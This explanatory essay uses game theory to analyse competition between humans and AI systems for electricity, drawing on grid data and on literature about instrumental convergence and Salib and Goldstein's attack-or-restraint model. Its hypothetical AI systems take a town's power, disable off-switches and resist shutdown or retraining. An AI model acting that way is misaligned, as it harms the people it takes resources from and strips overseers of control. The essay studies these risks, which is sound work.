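# Competition for resources between humans and AI: how to tell from game theory whether it is zero-sum, cooperative or destructive

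## The players, the resources and the basic kinds of game

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the firms that own those systems, compete for resources when they want the same electricity, computing power, land or money. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can help to establish whether one side's gain must be the other's loss, and whether two sides that each act sensibly in their own interest will reach a result that both dislike. The answers depend on what each side wants and what it can do to the other, so most of the work is describing these correctly before calculating anything.

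An invented example will carry the vocabulary. A town and an AI system that runs its own data centre share a region whose power stations supply 100 units of electricity, and both claim them. The stations that the town had before the AI system arrived supply 40 of the units; stations that opened together with the data centre supply the other 60. The town wants power for its homes, hospital and workshops. The AI system wants it for computation, which is useful for almost any goal it might have. ("Wants" is shorthand here: the system's choices consistently favour outcomes in which it has more electricity.)

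Electricity is a rival resource, meaning that what one user consumes is unavailable to others. A unit of electricity that runs the data centre's chips cannot also run the town's water pumps, whereas both sides could use the same weather forecast. But rivalry is a property of the resource and does not by itself determine which game the two sides are playing.

### Three small games

A player is a participant whose choices the model includes and who prefers some outcomes to others. A strategy is a plan for what to do, which in a very small game is just a choice of one option. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. In the tables below, each side's payoff is the number of units it receives. This is a strong assumption, because it means the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first.

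Suppose each side files either a modest or a large claim with the grid operator. Equal claims split the power evenly. If the claims differ, the side with the large claim gets 70 units. Each cell lists the town's payoff first.

| | AI system: modest claim | AI system: large claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Town: modest claim** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Town: large claim** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a zero-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total (here 100), so one side's gain is the other's loss. The newsletter post *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* explains that the name comes from subtracting a constant from the payoffs (here 50 from each), which makes every cell add up to zero without changing the players' incentives.

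When both sides make large claims, the game is at its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If either the town or the AI system alone switches to a modest claim, it drops from 50 units to 30. In every other cell of the table, at least one side would gain by switching. Like every zero-sum game, this one allows no Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

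Now suppose a contract already splits the delivered power equally, and the two sides only have to choose a technical standard for their equipment. The new standard lets all 100 units through, and the old one lets through 80. If the two sides choose different standards, the grid fails.

| | AI system: new standard | AI system: old standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Town: new standard** | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
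| **Town: old standard** | 0, 0 | 40, 40 |

This is a common-interest game, in which the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome. Both sides are as selfish as before, but the contract has removed their reason to disagree. They can still get stuck on the old standard, because both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. Moving together to the new standard would be a Pareto improvement, but a side that moves alone gets nothing.

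Most of the difficult cases lie between these two. We get one by changing a single cell in the earlier example of modest and large claims, so that when both sides claim a large amount, they overload the lines and 20 units are lost.

| | AI system: modest claim | AI system: large claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Town: modest claim** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Town: large claim** | 70, 30 | 40, 40 |

The result is a mixed-motive game, in which the two sides' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want to avoid the overload, but each would like the other to hold back. A large claim is still the better reply to anything the other side does (70 instead of 50 against a modest claim, 40 instead of 30 against a large one), so two large claims remain the only Nash equilibrium. This time the equilibrium is bad for both sides, because two modest claims would give each of them 10 units more.

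Inflated claims are common on real grids. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres often ask for larger connections than they need at first. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the queue for grid connections in Texas reportedly held requests for more than 474 gigawatts in August 2026, while the record peak for the whole grid was a little over 90 gigawatts. About 90% of the projects in the queue were data centres. The head of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the requested demand would never materialise.

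Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, cite a catalogue of the 144 games in which two players have two options each and only the ranking of outcomes matters. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The catalogue covers possible games, not how often people meet them, and for the real world the paper offers only the belief that pure conflict is "relatively rare" there too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* goes further and describes virtually all dealings between people as mixed-motive. Neither claim shows that a given contest over electricity has much common interest, but both are reasons not to assume a game is zero-sum merely because the resource is limited. Even a fixed quantity leaves room for gains when the sides value different parts of it. If the town most needs power in the evening and the data centre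 can do much of its work at night, dividing the supply by hours may suit both better than an even split around the clock.

### Waste and dispossession

People call a contest "destructive" for two largely unrelated reasons. One is waste, when resources are destroyed, overused or spent on fighting, so the total shrinks. The other is dispossession, when the weaker side ends with less than its no-interaction baseline, even if nothing is wasted. A side's no-interaction baseline is what it would have if the other side did not exist. In this example, the town is the weaker side, and its baseline is 40 units, the output of the stations it had before the AI system came.

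The last table contains a pure case of each. When both sides make large claims, the overload destroys 20 units, but the town still gets its 40 and is no worse off than it would be without the AI system. When the town makes a modest claim and the AI system makes a large one, all 100 units reach a user, but the town gets only 30.

A larger total can therefore leave the town worse off. A move from 40 each to 30 for the town and 70 for the AI system raises the total from 80 to 100, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because the town loses 10. No Pareto improvement can then reverse that loss, because every unit the town regains must come from the AI system. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-efficient, which does not imply that the division is fair.

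A possible example of waste outside the invented region is the power plant that a data centre builds for itself because its grid connection is delayed. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Any power system needs some spare capacity for breakdowns, so only the part of the surplus that a shared grid would have made unnecessary counts as waste.

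### Who competes for electricity today

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption at those that focus on AI rose by 50%. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (IEA, 2026) puts world consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. The IEA projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world consumption. These shares are small, but data centres cluster in certain places, and a household competes for electricity with the ones on its own grid.

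The companies that own or rent data centres compete with other customers for electricity. These companies file the applications, sign the contracts and keep the profits, so the present game is between humans, some of whom want so much power because of AI. It is also a mixed-motive game. Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* reports on a study by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, and the Energy Systems Integration Group, which modelled one very large new customer joining a grid under dozens of scenarios. Other customers' rates fell by around 6% in some scenarios and rose by roughly 9% in others. Much depended on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the new customer used as much power as it had announced, and what the rules made it pay. Where rates fall and the newcomer also profits, its arrival is a Pareto improvement for the two groups. Where rates rise, the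 other customers are worse off, even if the data centre's owner gains more than they lose.

A dispute around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, shows how hard it can be to tell how much a data centre has harmed its neighbours. Liberty Utilities serves about 49,000 customers on the Californian side, with a peak load of 141 megawatts, and buys most of its power from the Nevada utility NV Energy. NV Energy told Liberty that it would not extend their supply agreement again. In *Resolution E-5458* (2026), California's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, allowed Liberty to invite bids from other suppliers. The resolution says that data centres and other large users are seeking power in northern Nevada, and that NV Energy ended the agreement because of this new demand. However, the footnote for that explanation cites Liberty's own filing, so it is Liberty's account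 and not a finding by the regulator.

NV Energy rejects this account. Its fact sheet, *Liberty Utilities Agreement*, says the plan dates from a 2009 sale of assets, which was made on the assumption that Liberty would one day find its own supply. It also says data centres "did not change NV Energy's position". Small Business Utility Advocates, a group that protested against Liberty's request, gave this some support when it told the California Public Utilities Commission that NV Energy had announced in a 2024 filing that it would end the service in 2025. It is less clear why the agreement is to end now, after years of extensions. NV Energy ties the end to a new transmission line, Greenlink West, which the Commission expects in December 2027, while Liberty ties it to demand from large users.

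Both utilities promise to keep the power on. But South Lake Tahoe's mayor, Cody Bass, expects higher rates (Laschinsky 2026, *What's really going on with Tahoe's power situation?*). Bidding to become Liberty's new energy supplier had closed by 2 December 2026, and Liberty expects the new supply to begin in 2028 (Peterson 2026, *Competitive bidding window for new Liberty energy supplier has closed*).

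If rates do rise, whether data centres have dispossessed Tahoe's households depends on the no-interaction baseline, which here means the rates they would pay if Nevada had no data centres. If NV Energy is right, Liberty would have had to look for a new supplier anyway, and only the extra price of bidding against data centres counts as a loss. If Liberty is right, the loss also includes the favourable terms of the old agreement. The two utilities are in effect disagreeing about the baseline, so knowing the size of the eventual bill won't settle which of them is right.

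No AI system is a player in this dispute, but in most models of competition between humans and AI, the AI system pursues its own goals and can claim resources, trade or fight on its own behalf. Evidence about today's electricity market can inform these models' assumptions about grids and prices, but not about an AI system's motives, because the motives in that market are those of companies and their customers.

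### When many count as one player

Treating "the town" as one player is a simplification, because its people disagree. Game theorists often treat a firm or a state the same way. This is reasonable when the members rank the outcomes under study in the same order and can make a joint decision and keep to it. A town whose council buys electricity for everyone comes close to meeting these conditions. So does a single AI system, and perhaps a set of copies with one goal, although copies that each draw power can also behave like separate users.

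"Humanity" is much harder to treat as a single player. If an AI system were about to take all 100 units, every resident would oppose it, so one human player may be enough to model that case. But the residents could easily disagree over a split of 70 to 30, because some of them may rent land to the data centre or own shares in the company that supplies its chips. Humanity also has no council that could bind its members. Treating "AI" as a single player raises the same doubts, since systems from rival developers may have different objectives and compete with one another for the same power.

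Merging players can distort a model's result as well as its detail. Dafoe and colleagues point out that pure conflict occurs almost only in games with two players, because a third usually gives at least one pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the remaining player. Reducing a situation with many players to "humans against AI" may therefore create the conflict that appears in the model's result. It leaves out alliances between humans and AI systems, such as one between a group of residents and an AI system that both profit from a deal at other residents' expense.

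Treating the town as a single player can also hide the dispossession of some of its residents. Suppose the town has two districts, each of which drew 20 units of electricity before the AI system arrived. The AI system then makes a deal with the northern district that leaves the north with 45 units and the south with 5. The town's total rises from 40 units to 50, which counts as a gain in a two-player model, even though the southern district has lost three quarters of its electricity.

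## Deciding whether the two sides' interests are opposed

The first table of claims to the region's electricity was zero-sum because it was based on the assumptions that each side always wants more units and values every unit equally. If either assumption is false, the two sides' interests may not be completely opposed, even though the supply is fixed. A modeller can ask the town's residents what they need power for, but an AI system's goals are harder to establish, especially if nobody has built the system yet and there is no behaviour to observe. Much of the literature is therefore about how to predict what an AI system would do while knowing almost nothing about its goals.

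### Why most goals might call for more resources

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might value only calculating the decimals of pi. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including survival and acquiring resources, a claim he calls the instrumental convergence thesis.

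Omohundro (2007) had already described such tendencies in *The Basic AI Drives* and expected them in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that few people have a drive to file their tax returns, although doing so serves most people's goals.

The argument is easiest to see for an open-ended goal, which more resources always advance at least a little. For example, an agent computing decimals of pi can always compute more of them with more electricity. According to Bostrom, even an agent that cared only about one small place would have some use for resources from elsewhere, because it could build defences around that place or compute better ways of arranging it. He adds that more resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that has no easy way to get them, or for one whose competitors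 are about as powerful as itself.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model in which the world is divided into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or yield new ones. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total.

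Now suppose humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and there is a way of extracting resources there that pays back whatever it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it. If the extra resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the humans' region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree. Call the best result elsewhere without the region's resources *u*, the result with them *u′*, and the most that events in the region could matter to the agent Δ. Every optimal plan still extracts resources there if

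*u′* > *u* + Δ.

If the AI system could use the town's electricity to do work it values at an extra 30, and it values the town's condition at 10 at most, it takes electricity from the town. Valuing the town's condition at 30 or more could be enough to stop it.

An agent can also care about a region without caring about what its inhabitants want. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to the humans' region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on, it burns all or all but one of the bits in the humans' region. If it values 1s in that region too, it turns the 0s there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, humans who wanted a particular mixture of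 0s and 1s lose it.

However, the extraction must yield more resources than it uses up, and the argument depends heavily on this condition. The model has no second player who plans a response. It treats human actions only as part of how their region reacts, which the agent can predict perfectly. If the town could cut the data centre's cables, the AI might lose more than it gained by taking the town's electricity, and the theorems would no longer apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade whenever trade brought in more than force, but they expect this to hold only as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

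A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 is about options instead of resources. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model before criticising it. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. The power of a state *s* is a measure of how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

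Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total discounted reward from the best possible course of action, *R*(*s*) is the reward in the starting state, and E is the average. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because power concerns only what the agent can still influence. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power under "most" assignments of rewards. If the agent has no other way into either set of futures, moving to the state with more options also tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour the state with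 more options as favour the other.

Suppose an AI system must sign one of two permanent contracts. One commits it to job A, while the other lets it choose between jobs B and C. The values 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three jobs in six ways. In four of them, the most valuable job is B or C, so the flexible contract is better. Being shut down for good is like a contract with only one job, and Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with most reward functions would avoid it. They also suggest that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others but, as Thorstad notes, they do not prove this.

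### What the critics accept and reject

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would then be rational. He finds some biases, including towards leaving less to chance and keeping the same desires, but none towards acquiring resources. Part of his case is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because trying would take time and would likely fail. A system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

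How damaging this is depends on the decision the system faces. If it makes only one choice, extra resources have no later use, so there is no reason to expect a bias towards them. When it makes a series of decisions, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. He warns that this is not the same as a bias towards resources, although the two can coincide. They probably would for electricity, since a data centre with more power can take on more kinds of work.

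Thorstad argues that the theorems can support the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival by seeking power only if they show that agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. It is not enough to show that power would help agents with many different goals, or even that they would pursue it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

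He also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by shuffling rewards among states and counting how many of the resulting assignments favour each action. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in Turner's model with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways and can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most assignments of rewards favour entering the network. One could reply that a capable agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. Training also doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, however many other crimes they could have committed.

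This seems right as an objection to forecasting an AI system's behaviour by counting possible goals, but it leaves open which goals training produces. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about those goals, partly because language models show a good grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best chatbot available, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. But a chatbot's answer about such an extreme plan is weak evidence of how an autonomous system would act when it could quietly draw more power than it was allotted.

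In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis against both critics. He defines an agent's position as the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest average payoff, and its goals are random in the sense that we have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another. If one position offers every lottery that a second offers and some others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries let the agent do better whatever it wants, it will choose the first position with probability 1.

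Tarsney argues that an agent that can extend its possibilities in every direction will accept at least a small risk to do so. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending an agent's possibilities in this way, although he concedes that treating them as if they do is a considerable idealisation. Gallow thinks it is trivially true that power is useful if we define it as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney admits that his results are elementary but thinks they still tell us something about behaviour.

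Most real choices add some possibilities and remove others. Whether an agent then gains power can depend on its goals, which Tarsney proves with an example of two positions and four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting it is one half instead of one third. No single ranking of positions by power could therefore predict both agents' choices.

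Tarsney thinks that convergence tells us most about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively little about an agent surrounded by strong rivals. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that they could not be averse to seeking power. His results support assuming that an AI system with unknown goals would rather have 70 units than 30 if it had to give up nothing for the extra 40, but they do not show how much it would give up, risk or destroy to get those 40 units.

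A desire for power also does not always set agents against each other. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend therefore has complete control over the order without reducing anyone else's control. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer, but he leaves it to others to work out exactly when seeking power means disempowering someone else. Electricity seems a harder case than pizza toppings because it is a rival resource, but that alone does not make the game zero-sum.

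### Testing for a zero-sum game

It matters whether a game is zero-sum because a special result then applies. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of strategies. Each such game has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee itself and that the other can prevent it from exceeding. To do this, the players may need mixed strategies, which means choosing between their options at random with fixed probabilities. If *U*(*p*, *q*) is the first player's average payoff when the players use the mixed strategies *p* and *q*, the theorem states that

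max over *p* of min over *q* of *U*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *U*(*p*, *q*).

Suppose that every night the AI system can draw extra power from the town's supply through either a northern line, which would give it 20 units, or a southern line, which would give it 10. The town can watch only one line a night, and the AI system gets nothing from a line the town is watching. Each cell lists the units that the AI system gains and the town loses.

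| | AI system: northern line | AI system: southern line |
|---|---|---|
| **Town: watches northern line** | 0 | 10 |
| **Town: watches southern line** | 20 | 0 |

If the town always watched the northern line, the AI system would switch to the southern one and gain 10 units every night. The town does better by watching the northern line with a probability of two thirds, which limits the AI system's average gain to about 6.7 units whichever line it uses. The AI system can guarantee itself the same average by using the northern line with a probability of one third, so the value of the game to the AI system is about 6.7 units.

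In a zero-sum game like this one, the two sides have nothing to negotiate about. The town can even publish its probabilities without losing anything, as long as it keeps each night's choice secret. The AI system has no reason to make a promise that would help the town, because any such promise would reduce its own gains. A modeller who wrongly classifies a game as zero-sum will therefore conclude that every possible deal is pointless.

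Adding up the payoffs is not a reliable test, because each side's payoffs have their own arbitrary scale. Suppose the town's payoff is the number of units it receives and the AI system's payoff is twice the number it receives. A 50-50 split gives payoffs of 50 and 100, which total 150, while a 30-70 split gives 30 and 140, which total 170. The total depends on the split, but the two sides are as opposed as they would be without the doubling, because doubling all of one player's payoffs does not affect any of its choices.

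A better test is whether the game is strictly competitive. In a strictly competitive game, whenever both players change their strategies, mixed strategies included, either their average payoffs stay the same or one side gains and the other loses. Ilan Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that these games are just zero-sum games on different scales. In every strictly competitive game there is a positive number *a* and a number *b* such that, in every cell of the table,

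AI system's payoff = *b* − *a* × town's payoff.

In the example with the doubled payoffs, *a* is 2 and *b* is 200. To apply the test, a modeller can plot every cell as a point, with the town's payoff on one axis and the AI system's on the other. If all the points lie on one straight line that slopes downwards, the game is zero-sum apart from the units used for the payoffs. Otherwise, some combination of strategies, possibly including random choices, leaves both sides better off than another combination does, or leaves one better off without making the other worse off.

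### Why a fixed supply is not enough

When two sides always want more of a fixed supply, they rank all the guaranteed divisions of it in opposite orders. The town would rather get 60 units than 50, and 50 than 40, while the AI system would rather the town got less. Their interests are not necessarily wholly opposed, though, because they may still agree about gambles over how the supply is divided.

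Suppose that each additional unit is worth less to the town than the one before, because the first units run the hospital and the last ones light the football pitch. The town's payoff could then be 10 times the square root of its units, while the AI system's payoff equals its units. Both payoffs run from 0 for no electricity to 100 for all of it. We can compare a sure split of 40 to 60 with an even gamble in which the winner takes all 100 units.

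| Outcome | Town's payoff | AI system's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Town gets 40 units, AI system gets 60 | 63.2 | 60 |
| Town wins everything | 100 | 0 |
| AI system wins everything | 0 | 100 |
| Even gamble between the last two | 50 | 50 |

Both sides prefer the sure split to the gamble, even though the gamble wastes nothing, since the winner gets all 100 units. Each side's payoffs measure how that side chooses between risks, so we can compare the town's 63.2 with its 50 but not with the AI system's 60.

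The straight-line test gives the same answer. If a sure split gives the town a payoff of *t*, the town has *t*²/100 units and the AI system's payoff is 100 − *t*²/100. These points form a curve that bulges outwards from the line joining the two winner-take-all outcomes. When the town's payoff is 63.2, a sure split gives the AI system 60, while a gamble with the same payoff for the town gives the AI system only 36.8.

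The town prefers any sure split that gives it more than 25 units to the even gamble, because 25 units give it a payoff of 10 times the square root of 25, or 50, the same as the gamble. The AI system prefers any split that gives the town fewer than 50 units. Both sides therefore prefer any split between those limits to the gamble, but the limits offer the town little protection. Both could agree to a split that gives the town 30 units, for a payoff of 54.8, but if the town's baseline is 40 units, that split would still be dispossession.

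With the new payoffs, the table of modest and large claims is no longer zero-sum, because the points do not lie on a straight line. As the town's share rises from 30 units to 50 and then to 70, the AI system loses 20 each time, while the town gains 15.9 and then 13.0. If the two sides were about to toss a coin to decide which of them got 70 units, both would do better to agree on a sure split that gave the town 49. But none of the cells in the table involves chance, so the change does not affect what the two sides claim, and two large claims remain the only equilibrium. The common interest in avoiding risk matters when the alternative to a deal is a gamble, as a fight usually is.

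Some pairs of goals don't produce this common interest. If each side valued every unit equally, an even gamble would be as good for both as a sure 50-50 split, and the game would be zero-sum. Even when the game is not zero-sum, there may be no sure split that both sides prefer to the gamble. Suppose the AI system's task has a payoff of 100 if it gets at least 90 units and 0 otherwise. The system would turn down any sure split that gave it fewer than 90, because the gamble offers it an average payoff of 50. A split that gave it 90 would leave the town with 10 units and a payoff of 31.6, so the town would rather gamble.

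### Other reasons to agree

Two sides that are indifferent to risk can still have interests in common. The most obvious is avoiding a fight, since the losses from fighting can leave even the winner worse off than if it had accepted a smaller share.

Production can also give the two sides a shared interest. Suppose the AI system's forecasts would cut grid losses enough that 110 units arrived instead of 100, provided that the data centre and the town's power stations were both running normally. The sides could still quarrel over the extra 10 units, but neither would want to lose them. The newsletter post *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* makes a similar point about pay negotiations. Each extra dollar of salary is a gain for the employee and a loss for the employer, but both would rather have a deal than none.

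The sides may also trade a second good. Suppose the town owns a river, and the data centre needs some of the water for cooling. That water is worth 2 units of electricity to the town, and it would save the data centre 6 units that it now uses to run chillers. Both sides gain if the data centre gives the town between 2 and 6 units for the water, but they disagree about the amount, so this is a mixed-motive game. The gain gives the AI system a reason to trade with the town unless it would do better by seizing the river.

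One side may have a satiable goal, which gains little or nothing from resources beyond some amount. Suppose the supply is fixed at 100 units. If the AI system's task needs 60 units and the town needs 40, and neither has any use for more, there is no conflict. If the task needs 75, they are in conflict over 15. With open-ended goals, the conflict has no such limit, and the AI system would need to be more aligned for a bargain to leave the town with a tolerable share.

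Giving an AI system a satiable goal is harder than it looks. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. When it has finished, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it has a reason to check, and then a slightly weaker reason to check again. If acquiring more resources has no downside for it, it could go on acquiring them forever to run more checks.

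But the reasons become very weak as the system nears certainty of success, and this matters when the town can respond. A system that is already 99% sure of success can gain at most one percentage point from further checks, so it would not accept more than a 1% risk of total failure to carry them out. It might use up any electricity the town left unguarded, but even a small chance that the town would shut it down could deter it. The same small chance would do little to deter a system with an open-ended goal that could more than double its output by taking the town's share.

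## Writing the payoff table for attack and restraint

The threat of a shutdown may deter an AI system from taking the town's electricity, but it also gives the system a reason to disable the off-switch before anyone uses it. The town can likewise wait to see what the system does or shut it down while it still can. What two sides in this position do depends on how they value four outcomes: neither attacks, both attack, only the humans attack, or only the AI system attacks.

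### Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026) assign numerical payoffs to these outcomes in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They believe their model is the first formal model of competition between humans and AI systems of at least human ability. The two players are humans and AI, and each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI: attack | AI: restraint |
|---|---|---|
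| **Humans: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans: restraint** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. A company that replaces a disappointing model is therefore attacking it in this sense. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers aim to disempower their opponent permanently, because an opponent who survived a weaker attack could recover and retaliate. Restraint, which they call "ignore", means leaving the other side alone, even if an AI system pursues goals that no human shares.

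The payoffs reflect four assumptions. A successful attacker gets to use the resources that its victim would have consumed. Attacking has drawbacks, because it requires weapons, causes collateral damage and risks a counterattack. Attacking is better than being attacked and having to defend. Finally, two attacks destroy more than one, so the payoffs add up to 6000 in peace, 5000 after a one-sided attack and 2000 after a mutual one. Salib and Goldstein point out that the exact numbers do not matter as long as the relationships between them hold.

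If the AI system holds back, humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. If the AI system attacks, humans get 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI system does, which makes attack their dominant strategy. The same is true for the AI system. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The game in which two large claims overloaded the region's power lines was another example.

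If the payoffs measure amounts of a resource, mutual attack wastes two thirds of what the sides could have had. A one-sided attack wastes only a sixth but leaves its victim with nothing. The table does not show how much dispossession the other outcomes involve, because it has no baseline for what each side would have without the other. The 3000 that humans get in peace is not that baseline, because the AI system is still using resources and humans might have more without it.

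Salib and Goldstein explain why humans would attack an AI system that was leaving them alone, starting with the company that owns it. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law allows owners to delete their software. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, and if it does, the police and the government will probably side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein make this argument about "moderate-power" systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. Humans can switch off a weaker system, and they might be unable to threaten a much stronger one.

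This explanation makes it harder to treat humanity as one player. The company keeps the profit from replacing its system, but everyone bears the risk of retaliation. An attack could therefore be worth 5000 to the company's managers and much less than 3000 to humans as a whole. In that case only the managers are in a prisoner's dilemma with the AI system, and they are making the decision for everyone else.

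### The shared part and the opposed part

Each payoff in the table combines what the sides gain or lose together with what one takes from the other. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, separate the two by splitting a game into a cooperative and a competitive component. As *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explains, there is exactly one way to write any two-player game as the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. In every cell,

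shared part = (humans' payoff + AI's payoff) / 2

opposed part = (humans' payoff − AI's payoff) / 2.

The humans' payoff is the shared part plus the opposed part, and the AI's payoff is the shared part minus the opposed part.

| Outcome | Payoffs (humans, AI) | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1000, 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| Only humans attack | 5000, 0 | 2500 | 2500 |
| Only AI attacks | 0, 5000 | 2500 | −2500 |
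| Neither attacks | 3000, 3000 | 3000 | 0 |

If only the shared part counted, neither side would attack, because attacking lowers it by 500 when the opponent holds back and by 1500 when the opponent attacks. But in both cases the attacker gains 2500 from the opposed part, which is more than it loses from the shared part, so both sides attack. The opposed part is then 0 for each side, just as it was when both held back, while the shared part has fallen from 3000 to 1000.

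Kalai and Kalai also use the split to work out a settlement. The two sides choose the outcome with the largest shared part, and then one pays the other the value of the zero-sum game. In Salib and Goldstein's table that value is 0, so each side gets 3000 and nobody pays. Suppose instead that a mutual attack would leave the AI system with 2000 and the humans with nothing. The value of the zero-sum game to the humans drops to −1000, and the settlement gives them 2000 and the AI system 4000. A side that would do badly in a fight gets less even if there is no fight. The settlement requires a way to make payments and enforce the agreement, which Salib and Goldstein's table does not include.

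A more basic difficulty is that the method adds one side's payoffs to the other's, which can mislead if they have no common unit. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), a draft on the same method, suggests thinking of the payoffs as money or as something measurable in money. Doubling all the AI's payoffs changes nobody's choices, but it makes the shared part 4500 in peace and 5000 when only the AI system attacks. The calculation would then imply that the two sides have a common interest in humanity's defeat. The claim that peace produces the greatest total also depends on the units. In any units, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack.

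### How other numbers make a different game

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) measures two motives for attacking, which he calls greed and fear. Greed is what a side gains by attacking an opponent who holds back, here 5000 − 3000 = 2000. Fear is what it saves by attacking an opponent who also attacks, here 1000 − 0 = 1000. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, but changing one number in the table can remove either.

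Suppose a one-sided attack brings the attacker 2500 instead of 5000.

| | AI: attack | AI: restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 2500, 0 |
| **Humans: restraint** | 0, 2500 | 3000, 3000 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Greed has fallen to −500, so a side that expects restraint will hold back too. Fear is still 1000, so a side that expects an attack will attack. Peace and war are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on how much the sides trust each other. If *q* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3000*q* on average and attacking is worth 2500*q* + 1000(1 − *q*). Restraint is better only if *q* is more than two thirds, so two sides that both prefer peace can still go to war if each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back.

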